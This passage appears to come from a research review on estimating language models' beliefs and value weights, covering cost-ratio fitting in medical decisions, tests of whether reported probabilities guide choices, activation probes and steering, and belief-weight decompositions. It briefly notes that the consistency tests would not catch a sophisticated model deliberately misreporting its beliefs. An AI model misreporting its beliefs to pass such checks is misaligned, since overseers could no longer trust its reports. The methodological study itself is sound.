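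However, guessing would also do well. In every problem, each option is better on at least one attribute, so often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the three levels are equally common and models choose the option that is better on more attributes, a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would be right about 59% of the time when the choices match. Three in four is only somewhat better. Some settings did worse than guessing. GPT-5 nano without extended reasoning made the predicted choice on 86.5% of the software problems but named the main driver on only 36.8%, so it seems to be systematically mistaken about what guides its choices.

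The coefficients also mix beliefs with weights. Freedman and Toni tell the model what to aim for, such as the best outcome for the patient after five years. A model may have a large coefficient for adherence only because it believes that patients who keep taking a drug do better, and two models with different coefficients may disagree only about medical facts. To separate beliefs from weights, a researcher would have to ask the model how much it thinks each attribute affects the outcome, as Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability of illness.

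### Ratios that the data barely determine

In several cases, the models Yamin and colleagues studied almost always deferred. The fitted penalty for deferring was then close to zero, and the choices reveal little about how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm.

Suppose a model reports probabilities of illness between 20% and 80% for all its patients and defers on every one. A false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 0.1. If a miss also costs 1, the model should rule out illness below 10%, diagnose it above 90% and defer in between. If a miss costs 10, it should rule out illness only below 1%. No patient is below 10% or above 90%, so the model should always defer under either set of costs. If the model gave a diagnosis or ruled out illness for a few patients, those answers would help the program choose between the two sets, but its estimate of the cost of a miss relative to a false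 alarm would then depend on those few answers.

The wording of the question may have caused the frequent deferrals. It asks whether the model can decide if the patient is likely to have the condition, and a model could answer no because it has too little information, without weighing the cost of further tests. The same prompt also asks what the model would decide if it had to. These forced answers exist for every patient, so a researcher could use them to estimate the ratio of misses to false alarms.

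Errors in the reported probabilities could also distort the ratios. When Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probability again, the answers typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points. Averaging five answers per patient and refitting the costs changed the median ratio by less than 2%, and adding random errors with a standard deviation of five points changed it by at most 2.5%. Random errors are therefore not a serious problem here.

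These checks don't cover errors that always go in the same direction. If a model reports half the odds of illness that it uses when it decides, the fitted weight on misses relative to false alarms will be twice what it should be, however many patients the researcher adds. The method assumes that the model decides using the belief it reports, and that assumption needs to be tested separately.

Manski suggests letting people report a range of probabilities, partly because some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea. A range would also show how uncertain the weights estimated from a model's choices are. If a model switches from sending patients home to referring them to hospital at a probability it describes as 10% to 20%, it weights a miss between 4 and 9 times as heavily as a false alarm.

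### Changing the costs and changing the belief

If a model's decisions combine beliefs with weights, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. To test this, Yamin and colleagues stated the penalty for each error and for deferring in some prompts, which should change only the weights. In others they stated the true probability of illness for that patient, estimated from the medical data, which should change only the belief.

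When the costs were stated, the implied ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but many stopped short, some overshot, and some moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5's ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's did so more often than any other model's.

In a more demanding test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether the method could predict how much a prompt would help. They measured help as the percentage fall in the total stated cost of a model's errors and deferrals. Suppose a simulated decision-maker with the model's reported beliefs would incur a total of 100 if it acted on the model's fitted costs and 70 if it acted on the stated costs. The predicted gain is 30%. If the real model's total falls from 110 to 88 after the prompt, the actual gain is 20%. They repeated this comparison for each model, task and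 set of stated costs.

| What the prompt stated | Predicted by changing | Correlation between predicted and actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Costs, to the stated ones | 0.56 |
| Costs | Costs, to those fitted after the prompt | 0.91 |
| True probability | Belief, to the true probability | −0.26 |
| True probability | Belief, to the true probability, and costs, to those fitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

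Telling the models the costs had roughly the same effect as changing their weights while holding their beliefs fixed. The prediction was imperfect at 0.56, and the rise to 0.91 suggests the main reason was that the models only partly adopted the stated costs. But the 0.91 is not a forecast, because the program estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose effects it was then supposed to predict.

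The 0.91 figure also doesn't show that beliefs stayed the same. A higher probability of illness and a higher cost for missing it affect choices in the same way, so a change in belief can appear as a change in the fitted costs. When Yamin and colleagues stated the costs in the question that asks for the probability, GPT-5's answers differed from its usual ones by 11 to 14 points, not much more than when they repeated the question. Llama's answers differed by 22 points and DeepSeek's by 16, compared with 10 and 9 respectively when the question was repeated.

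Small models' stated probabilities shift more when the models must also make a decision. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small Gemma and Qwen models cases from 20 public data sets, such as whether a student will drop out of university. They first asked for the probability alone and then, in a new conversation with the same evidence, for the probability and a decision with stated costs. When the models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities moved 16 to 24 points more than sampling noise would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just reported. Training the models on their own original estimates and the actions that followed from them reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. Researchers who state the costs to small models without such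 training can't assume that the models' beliefs stay the same.

Stating the true probability did not act like a change of belief. The models that should have gained most from better probabilities tended to gain slightly less than the others. The prediction worked only after the program re-estimated the costs, and the new estimates put a higher cost on deferring relative to errors, meaning that the models deferred less once the question contained a probability. The cost ratios also changed substantially when the stated probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which should have given it no new information about the patient.

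Yamin and colleagues conclude that supplying a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its information. Two other explanations also fit. The models may not have been using the probabilities they reported, in which case the original cost estimates were wrong and the new ones are better. Or the sentence supplying the probability may have changed a different belief. Its phrase "has been estimated" suggests that somebody has already examined the evidence and that further tests would add little. A model that drew this conclusion would defer less even if it gave errors the same weight.

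Whichever is right, the result is a problem for any design that holds beliefs fixed by stating them. In the earlier example, telling both medical models that 10% of such patients are ill shows how their cost ratios differ only if reading the figure doesn't change those ratios. If it does, the researcher learns how the models weigh errors when given a probability, which may differ from how they weigh them when they have to judge the patient themselves.

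Stating the probability in the question could also change how similar two models appear. Suppose that when two models estimate the probability themselves, one treats deferring as 0.1 times as bad as a false alarm and the other as 0.4 times as bad. When the question states the probability, both treat it as 0.5 times as bad. A study with stated probabilities would find that they share a weight, though in ordinary use the first defers far more readily than the second. Researchers should therefore estimate the weights both ways. If stating the probability multiplies every model's weight by about the same factor, it matters little for comparing models.

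### Comparing implied ratios between models

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) provide the best data for such comparisons in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 written descriptions of patients. Each model estimated the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, recommended what the patient should do. With only two actions, the odds of an emergency at which a model starts to refer patients show how much worse it treats a miss than a false alarm, as with the two medical models earlier. If it treats a miss as ten times as bad, those odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

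The models were similarly good at telling which patients were in more danger. In the clearest cases, a model gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But their implied cost ratios varied widely, from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies, and a model's ratio shifted when it reasoned for longer. This looks like factual agreement without evaluative agreement.

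The factual agreement is weaker than it looks. Two models can rank patients identically and still disagree about every probability, as models A and B did in the earlier example. Most of the models in the triage study also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Among patients given a 30% chance of needing emergency care, for example, the share who needed it was not 30%. Suppose two models refer the same patients, but one gives a borderline patient a probability of 10% and the other 25%. Their implied ratios are 9 and 3. They weigh misses differently if they decide using the probabilities they report, but their weights could be identical if they only use the probability scale differently when asked.

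A second estimate can help show what the difference means in practice. The researcher corrects each model's probabilities using cases with known outcomes, so that patients rated 30% need emergency care 30% of the time, and then recalculates the threshold. The corrected ratio describes the model's policy towards patients, while the uncorrected one describes its weights given the probabilities it reports. In the example, the two models would have the same corrected ratio.

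Ratios are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale. The difference between 2 and 4 is then the same as the difference between 10 and 20, and it doesn't matter whether the researcher divides misses by false alarms or the reverse. But moving from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%, while moving from 10 to 20 lowers it from 9% to 5%. Which change matters more depends on how many patients fall between the old and new thresholds.

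Models also differ in how far they follow stated priorities. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues told each model how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models generally followed these ratios closely if they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less, especially at the extremes. Small models without reasoning barely adjusted. Two capable models that act alike when a user states the priorities can still differ when nobody does, so a comparison of their values should use the ratios implied by their choices without instructions.

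### What these ratios can show about convergence

The first of these studies has four configurations, but two are the same GPT-5 model with different reasoning settings, so it covers three models. Those models don't form a series from less to more capable, which a claim about convergence needs. The triage study covers more models but yields only one ratio per configuration. These ratios can show how spread out the models are, but correlating two models requires a list of numbers for each, such as ratios for many kinds of error in many settings.

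Researchers would need to correct even a shrinking spread for estimation error. Suppose the log ratios have a variance of 0.5 among small models and 0.25 among large ones. If estimation error accounts for 0.3 of the first figure and 0.05 of the second, because large models choose more consistently, the true variance is 0.2 in both groups and the models have not converged. Researchers can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing random samples of the cases and fitting the costs to each one.

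Both studies are also about medicine, where models are trained on the same guidelines and developers have strong reasons to make them cautious. A shared reluctance to miss an illness might come from that training and be little evidence of how the models weigh jobs against emissions, or safety against freedom. The method can be used outside medicine. It needs a set of uncertain decisions, a probability for each and at least two ways of being wrong. Decisions about whether to approve a loan, release a prisoner or close a flooded road would all meet these requirements.

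## Testing whether a reported or decoded belief guides the choice

Implied cost ratios are correct only if the measured belief is the one that guides the choice, whether the model reports that belief or a small statistical program reads it from the model's internal states.

Suppose three models each refer patients to hospital when illness is likely enough. For each model, a researcher finds a patient the model is equally likely to refer or send home, asks the model how likely the patient is to be ill, and uses the answer to calculate how many times worse the model treats a miss than a false alarm.

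| Model | Probability behind the choice | Actual cost ratio | Probability the model reports | Estimated cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 4 | 20% | 4 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 10% | 9 |
| E | 10% | 9 | 20% | 4 |

Although models C and D have the same weights, D appears to weigh a miss more than twice as heavily as C does. Models C and E appear identical despite having different weights.

### Does the decision reveal more than the report?

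In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues collect a reported probability and a decision for each patient in separate conversations, and then look up whether the patient really was ill. If the report contains everything the model knows that matters to the decision, then among patients with the same reported probability, the decision should be unrelated to who is ill. Statisticians call this *conditional independence* and write it as

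$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

where $a$ is the decision, $\theta$ is the patient's true condition and $p$ is the reported probability. The reasoning is that the model never sees the true condition, so its decision can depend on it only through its belief. Once the belief is fixed, any remaining variation in the decision is noise, and noise can't distinguish the sick from the healthy.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, refers 50 of them and sends 50 home. If 30% of each group turn out to be ill, the model passes the test. If 40% of the referred patients are ill but only 20% of those sent home, it fails, because it used information in its decisions that it left out of its report. The model can pass even if its report is inaccurate, for example if only 10% of each group were ill.

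Yamin and colleagues ran the test on the four diagnostic tasks and four model configurations from their study of cost ratios, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. In all 16 combinations of task and model configuration, the decisions contained information about the patient's condition that the reported probability lacked. Recalibrating the reported probabilities did not change this.

To measure how much the reports left out, one study trained a program to predict who was ill, first from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error on new patients by 15% on average for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5–6% for DeepSeek's R1 and both settings of OpenAI's GPT-5. The reduction was reliably above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

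Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, but a 5% reduction can occur alongside a large difference. In the example of the 100 patients, using the decision lowers the squared error from 0.21 to 0.20, also about 5%, although the referred patients are ill twice as often as the others.

A model can also fail the test even if its report and decision come from the same belief. Suppose its belief about a patient is 30%, but it reports 22% one time and 38% the next. Its decision is another noisy signal of that belief, so the report and decision together contain more information than the report alone. The models' reports vary when the question is repeated, so noise could explain part of the result. Averaging several reports for each patient before running the test would show how much.

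The test also can't detect a systematic distortion, which affects the estimated cost ratios far more than such noise does. Suppose model D always reports four ninths of the odds it uses to decide. Patients with the same reported probability then also have the same probability underlying D's choice, so D's decisions add no information and D passes, but its estimated cost ratio is 9 instead of 4.

A model that reported random numbers and decided by tossing a coin would also meet the first condition. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second, which requires that as the reported probability rises, a model's choices shift towards the actions that are better if the patient is ill. The results clearly met this second condition in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one, Llama on fever in children. In the other six, the results were compatible with it but inconclusive.

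Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when some roughly rational decision-maker could sincerely hold the reported beliefs and make the same choices. For model D, this would be someone who puts the probability at 10% and weighs a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm. Passing therefore means only that the reports are consistent with the data. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model.

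### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief about a case as a hidden number between 0 and 1, which they call a *latent* belief. They infer this number from many answers, each of which reflects it imperfectly.

Researchers tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment had produced the higher average result. Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked for a probability, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision and also stated a rule for making it, in one of three equivalent forms. For example,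 a model might read that it should screen if the probability is at least 10%, that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, or that a bet wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one if not.

For each yes-or-no question $j$, the latent belief $z$ determines the odds that the model acts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The slope $\beta_j$ describes how sharply the model's choices respond to its belief, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ together give the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. Each question has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, but all 16 answers about a case share one $z$. The numerical report sets the scale of $z$, because the method assumes that a model's reports equal $z$ on average.

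Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. After accounting for the inferred belief, the decisions of highly capable models contained little additional information about the truth, which suggests that noise explains some of the earlier failures. But this is only indirect evidence, because the two studies tested different models and measured the additional information differently.

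Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions. It would have helped if a model had also favoured screening some patients for reasons other than their chance of being ill, such as treatment helping younger patients more. So there is little sign in these tasks that case-specific preferences were mistaken for beliefs.

For the best models, a single numerical report gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers, so a researcher can probably ask these models for a probability once and lose little predictive performance. Asking only once would lose much more with weak models, so a trend in the weights between small and large models could come partly from differences in the quality of their reports.

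The questions with stated rules can also reveal the distortion that the independence test misses. If model D is told to refer patients with at least a 20% chance of illness, it will start referring at a reported probability of 10%. Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined in detail, started to act at a belief close to the instructed threshold, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B started further from it. The weaker models' thresholds also depended on the form of the rule, and models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. A fixed distortion in the reports would shift the thresholds for all three forms equally, so the weaker models must also have misapplied some of the rules or treated bets differently.

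The models were asked to reason in writing before answering each question, so a capable model could work out a probability and then compare it with the stated threshold. Such a model would look coherent on these questions even if it relied on something else when it answered with a single word.

Written reasoning also changes the belief itself. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B wrote several independent passages of reasoning about a case and then answered several times from each passage. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. A researcher who takes the belief from one run and the choice from another can therefore pair a choice with a belief that did not produce it. Taking both from the same passage or averaging over many runs avoids this.

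### Reading a belief from a model's activations

A *linear probe* estimates a belief without asking the model for it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The probe multiplies each activation $h_i$ by a coefficient $v_i$ and adds up the products with a constant $c$:

$$\text{estimate} = c + \sum_i v_i h_i$$

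To train the probe, researchers record the language model's activations for many examples with known answers, such as statements labelled true or false. They then fit the probe's coefficients to the labels without changing the language model. If the probe is also accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract, but this does not show that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably detect which language a question is in, whether or not the language affects the model's answer.

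*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares beliefs decoded in this way with the beliefs models reported and with how they played. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the prompt states how many points each combination earns. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to work out from past rounds. The others are a form of poker, where the model has to guess an opponent's card, and the party game The Chameleon, where it has to guess a secret word and the one player who doesn't know it. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it chose its move.

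The decoded estimates were more accurate than the models' own reports for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word, which the researchers decoded without training a probe, by comparing the activations with the model's internal representations of the candidate words.

The models made poor use of the information the probes found. In the A-or-B games, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more points than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Choosing the best reply to the models' reported beliefs would also have improved their play, even though those reports were less accurate than the decoded beliefs.

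Much of the lost score came from the models' bias toward the letter A. They often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. When Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter A. A researcher who overlooked this bias and assumed that the models acted on the decoded beliefs might conclude that they cared little about points. Researchers should therefore remove letter bias from the choices before estimating weights from decoded beliefs, as they do when fitting utilities.

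Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the decoded beliefs cause the choices. They used *steering*, which adds a multiple of the probe's coefficients to the model's activations while it is choosing. This shifts the decoded belief, for example towards an opponent who nearly always plays A. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made against such an opponent. In the A-or-B games, the choices moved closer in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The result was near chance for GPT-OSS in poker, and also in The Chameleon, where the steering direction came from the untrained comparison with words. The decoded belief seems to affect choices in some games, but only weakly.

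One objection is that the choice may depend on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues reply that their conclusion would still hold, because accurate information was available to the model and it failed to use it. That reply is adequate for a study of why models play badly, but the objection still applies to estimating weights, because a researcher needs the belief behind the choice, even if that belief is inaccurate.

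The independence test would not settle this either, although Yamin and colleagues designed it to work with any way of measuring beliefs. Suppose a probe has learned to identify ill patients better than the model does. The model's decision then gives no information about who is ill beyond the decoded probability, so the probe passes even if the model never used that probability. It is more useful to check whether the decoded or the reported probability better predicts the model's choices.

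### Why a utility probe does not give the weights

Linear probes can also predict preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained them to predict each outcome's utility, and how much that utility varied, from the activations for that outcome alone. As models grew larger, the probes' accuracy at predicting choices approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers conclude that large models represent utility internally.

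Even a perfect utility probe would return only the total utility, which combines beliefs and weights. In the earlier example of four policies, a model with weights of 2 and 1 gives policy A a utility of 7, and so would a model with weights of 1 and 4.

In principle, a researcher could combine a utility probe with a separate belief probe for each consequence and estimate the weights by regression. Errors in any of these probes would affect the estimated weights, and the belief probes would have to measure expected consequences without also picking up how much the model approves of the outcome.

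### When one kind of good passes for another

Some models conflate different kinds of value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models and people to rate 68 sentences for morality and for grammar. The sentences described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Qwen rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

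Grammar ratings depended on morality, but moral ratings hardly depended on grammar. Moral content also affected ratings of economic value. When Cho and colleagues added an object with a known price to each scene, such as a watch or a clock, Qwen's economic ratings followed the morality of the action more closely than the price. This result is harder to interpret because the models rated the economic value of the whole sentence, which could reasonably include the value of the action, and there were no human ratings for comparison. The largest closed models showed little entanglement, although GPT-5.4 nano's economic ratings correlated at 0.46 with its moral ones.

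Cho and colleagues found a similar overlap in the activations. They averaged the activations for 48 sentences about good actions, subtracted the average for 48 about bad ones, and treated the result as a moral direction. They did the same for grammar and price. In several models, a sentence's position along the grammar direction depended partly on its moral content. Reversing the moral component of Qwen2.5 7B's activations raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, so moral content had been interfering. (Removing the component without reversing it gave unreliable results.)

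A probe for beliefs about policies could have the same fault. If a probe meant to measure how much a model expects a policy to raise incomes also picks up how much the model approves of the policy, two models that both approve will appear to share a forecast, because their weights have influenced the measurement of their beliefs. Cho and colleagues found the effect in models' ratings as well as in their activations, so reported beliefs have the same problem.

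### Objections to belief probes

A long-standing objection is that a probe may learn what people would say instead of what the model believes. Most true statements are also widely accepted, so a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements can score well by detecting common opinion. For example, many people still repeat that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a probe that rates this as true is probably tracking common opinion. If the training and test sets both included many statements on which popular opinion is wrong, the results would show which of the two the probe tracks.

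Games avoid much of this problem because no text on the internet states which card an opponent holds in a newly dealt hand. Sobotka and colleagues could therefore train their probes on facts that the game itself determines. Most consequences of policies have no comparable record of the facts, which is one reason other researchers have tried to find a direction that represents truth without using labels in the search.

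With supervised probes, it can also be unclear whether the model or the probe computed the answer. Yamin and colleagues point out that labels bring in outside information, which makes it hard to interpret the result as the model's own belief. Sobotka and colleagues address this by limiting their probes to simple arithmetic and comparing them with an equally simple predictor that sees only the facts in the prompt. That predictor was near chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the activations must contain something the model had computed.

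The same predictor nearly matched the probe on the opponent's probability of choosing A, which can be estimated by counting past moves. The finding that better replies were available in 95% of games was based on the model's belief about this probability, so it may show only that the model kept a tally of past moves and didn't use it well.

Another objection is that probes often fail on new kinds of data. Sobotka and colleagues tested theirs on new games, but the same procedure had generated them. Cho and colleagues ran a harder test by applying their moral direction to 464 scenarios from earlier studies and their price direction to new objects. The price direction correlated with real prices at 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.78 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.49 in Mistral Small 24B, and it didn't track unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. But it picked up moral content when the sentences described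 good or bad actions. A probe can therefore work on new examples and still fail where beliefs and values occur together, as they do in almost every policy question.

The choice of layer can also change the result. In Qwen2.5 7B, the positions of sentences along the moral and price directions correlated at −0.80 in the middle layers and at 0.37 in an early layer. If researchers choose the layer separately for each model, two models could appear to differ because the probes read them at different stages of processing.

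### What a probe needs before it can compare models

Two models have different activations, so a probe trained on one can't simply be applied to the other. Researchers would have to train one probe per model and compare the probes' estimates for the same outcomes. All the probes should be trained on the same labelled statements about consequences, such as whether a past tax cut raised employment by more than a given amount. Otherwise, a difference between the estimates could come from the training examples.

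Training both probes on the same labels pulls them towards the same answers, which can make two models' beliefs look more alike than they are. Researchers should therefore compare the probes' estimates on outcomes whose consequences nobody knows yet. As a further control, they can train equally simple predictors on the text alone. If these predictors agree with each other as closely as the probes do, the probes' agreement is weak evidence that the models share beliefs.

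The probes also need to be similarly accurate. Suppose two models weigh harm twice as heavily as freedom, and the probes measure freedom perfectly. If errors make up 10% of the variation in one model's decoded harm estimates and 50% in the other's, regression will give harm weights of about 1.8 and 1.0 instead of 2, assuming that harm and freedom are uncorrelated and the errors are random. The models would seem to weigh harm differently only because one probe is less accurate. Researchers can train the better probe on less data to match the other's accuracy, or estimate each probe's error and correct for it.

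Finally, changing the decoded belief should change the choice. If steering raises a model's estimate of how many deaths a policy would prevent, the model should choose that policy more often, and stronger steering should have a larger effect. Equally strong steering in a random direction should have much less effect. The model's estimates of other consequences and its ratings of unrelated moral questions should also stay roughly the same. Otherwise, the steering may have changed the model's evaluation of the policy instead of its prediction of what the policy would do.

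Outside researchers can run these checks only on models whose activations they can access, and the public interfaces of closed models such as GPT-5 don't provide activations. For closed models, outside researchers have to rely on reported beliefs and test whether those beliefs match the models' decisions, unless the developers run the probes themselves.

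## Swapping beliefs and weights between models

A researcher who has estimated two models' beliefs and weights can combine model 1's beliefs with model 2's weights to calculate the utilities model 2 would have if it expected what model 1 expects. Swapping only the beliefs or only the weights shows how much each contributes to a similarity score.

### Two recomputed scores

To measure evaluative agreement, the researcher gives both models the same beliefs, lets each keep its own weights, and recalculates the correlation between their utilities. To measure factual agreement, the researcher gives both models the same weights and lets each keep its own beliefs.

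In the earlier example of four policies, the models have opposite weights for harm avoided and freedom, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and model 2 at first confuses policies B and C. The swaps give these results:

| Beliefs | Weights | Model 1's utilities (A, B, C, D) | Model 2's utilities (A, B, C, D) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | Each model's own | 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5, 1, 8, 4 | −0.6 |
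| Model 1's for both | Each model's own | 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5, 8, 1, 4 | 0.8 |
| Model 2's for both | Each model's own | 7, 2, 7, 2 | 5, 1, 8, 4 | 0.8 |
| Each model's own | Model 1's for both | 7, 7, 2, 2 | 7, 2, 7, 2 | 0 |
| Each model's own | Model 2's for both | 5, 8, 1, 4 | 5, 1, 8, 4 | −0.96 |

The models seem to have opposite preferences when each uses its own beliefs, but their preferences correlate at 0.8 when both use the same beliefs, whichever model supplies them. Model 2's mistake was therefore hiding a good deal of evaluative agreement.

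The score for factual agreement is either 0 or −0.96, depending on whose weights both models use. The models' beliefs about harm correlate at 0.8, but their beliefs about freedom correlate at −0.8. Model 1's weights emphasise harm and model 2's emphasise freedom, so the choice of weights changes the score. The earlier similarity formula gave a single value only because it assumed that two models agree equally well about every consequence.

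The evaluative agreement score can also depend on the reference. It doesn't here because model 2 only mixes up two policies, which leaves harm and freedom uncorrelated. If model 2 instead believed that harm avoided and freedom kept had a correlation of 0.5, giving both models its beliefs would produce the score of 0.93 calculated earlier.

Before swapping beliefs or weights, a researcher should rebuild each model's utilities from its own beliefs and weights and check that they match the utilities fitted to its choices. Suppose the rebuilt utilities of two models correlate at 0.2, but the fitted ones correlate at 0.6. The models are then reacting similarly to something missing from the list of consequences, and the swap can't explain that part of their similarity.

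### The same problem in wage gaps

Labour economists have used a similar calculation since the 1970s. The *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, which Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, describes in detail, splits a difference in average pay between two groups. One part comes from differences in characteristics such as education and experience, and the other from differences in how much employers pay for those characteristics. With a single characteristic and no fixed amount of pay, the formula is

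$$\bar{Y}_A-\bar{Y}_B=(\bar{X}_A-\bar{X}_B)\,\beta_A+\bar{X}_B\,(\beta_A-\beta_B)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average pay, $\bar{X}$ its average experience and $\beta$ the pay it receives for each year of experience.

Suppose men average 10 years of experience and earn £2 an hour for each year, while women average 8 years and earn £1 for each. Men then earn £20 an hour and women £8, a gap of £12. At the men's rate, the two extra years of experience explain £4 of the gap and the difference in rates explains £8. At the women's rate, experience explains only £2 and the difference in rates explains £10. Economists call this dependence on the choice of rate the *index number problem*.

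The same formula applies to the difference between two models' utilities for one outcome, with beliefs in place of experience and weights in place of rates of pay. Model 1's utility for policy B is 7 and model 2's is 1, a gap of 6. With model 1's weights as the reference, the difference in beliefs contributes 5 to the gap and the difference in weights contributes 1. With model 2's weights as the reference, they contribute 7 and −1. The difference in weights therefore seems to raise model 1's utility relative to model 2's in the first case and lower it in the second.

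Such reversals also happen with real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared death rates of men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of patients. With linear regression, one part of the decomposition changed sign in 27 subsets when the reference group was switched, though the change was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. Using a more flexible method, a large pretrained model for tabular data called TabPFN, didn't remove the problem. The sign changed in 76 subsets, and the change was significant in 19.

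In a subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men died 3.5 percentage points more often than women. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of that gap. With men as the reference, the same differences favoured men by 0.7 points, although that figure was not distinguishable from zero. A doctor who saw only the first analysis might look for reasons why men arrive sicker.

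Economists sometimes have a reason to prefer one reference. Jann explains that if employers discriminate only against women, the men's rates show what everyone would earn without discrimination. Language models offer no such reason, because neither model's weights are the undistorted ones. Another proposal is to average the two groups' rates. In the example, that gives harm and freedom equal weight and a factual agreement of −0.6, which is between the other two results but no more correct than either. Quintero and colleagues warn that averaging hides information when the two results have opposite signs, and they recommend reporting both.

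A researcher comparing many models could use each model's weights in turn and report the range of scores. The researcher could also take the weights from a survey of people, so that the score measures how much the models agree about the consequences that matter to those people.

A researcher also can't use the swap to say what percentage of a similarity score comes from beliefs. In the example, giving both models the same beliefs raises the correlation by 1.4, from −0.6 to 0.8, and giving both model 1's weights raises it by 0.6. Doing both raises it by only 1.6, because two identical models correlate at 1. The two gains therefore overlap by 0.4, which can't be assigned to beliefs or weights alone. Jann describes a three-part version of the decomposition that reports this overlap separately, as an interaction. Giving both models model 2's weights instead lowers the correlation by 0.36.

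### Own labels and consensus labels

The closest published analysis to such a swap is by Wang and colleagues, who studied which features of a question make a model choose to answer it. They had 20 models label 514 questions on 15 features, such as how obscene the question is, how much harm an answer could do, and whether the honest answer is an "uncomfortable truth" for the asker. They then estimated how much each feature changed a model's tendency to choose a question, once using the model's own labels and once using *consensus labels*, the most common label across models for each question and feature.

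A label is roughly a belief about the question, and the estimated effect of a feature is roughly a weight. Estimating a model's weights from its own labels accounts for that model's beliefs about the question, whereas using consensus labels assumes that all the models have the same beliefs.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between labellers that is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, averaged 0.57 across the features. It was 0.82 for obscenity and for how specific a question is to one culture, but only 0.30 for how ambiguous a question is.

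The effects estimated with the two sets of labels correlated at 0.64 across 660 combinations of model and feature level. The models' choices were the same in both analyses, so the differences come entirely from the labels. Wang and colleagues say the two sets give similar results overall, and the general pattern is similar, since the models avoid obscene questions and prefer well-written ones under both. But the individual estimates are much less stable. A correlation of 0.64 means that one set of effects accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

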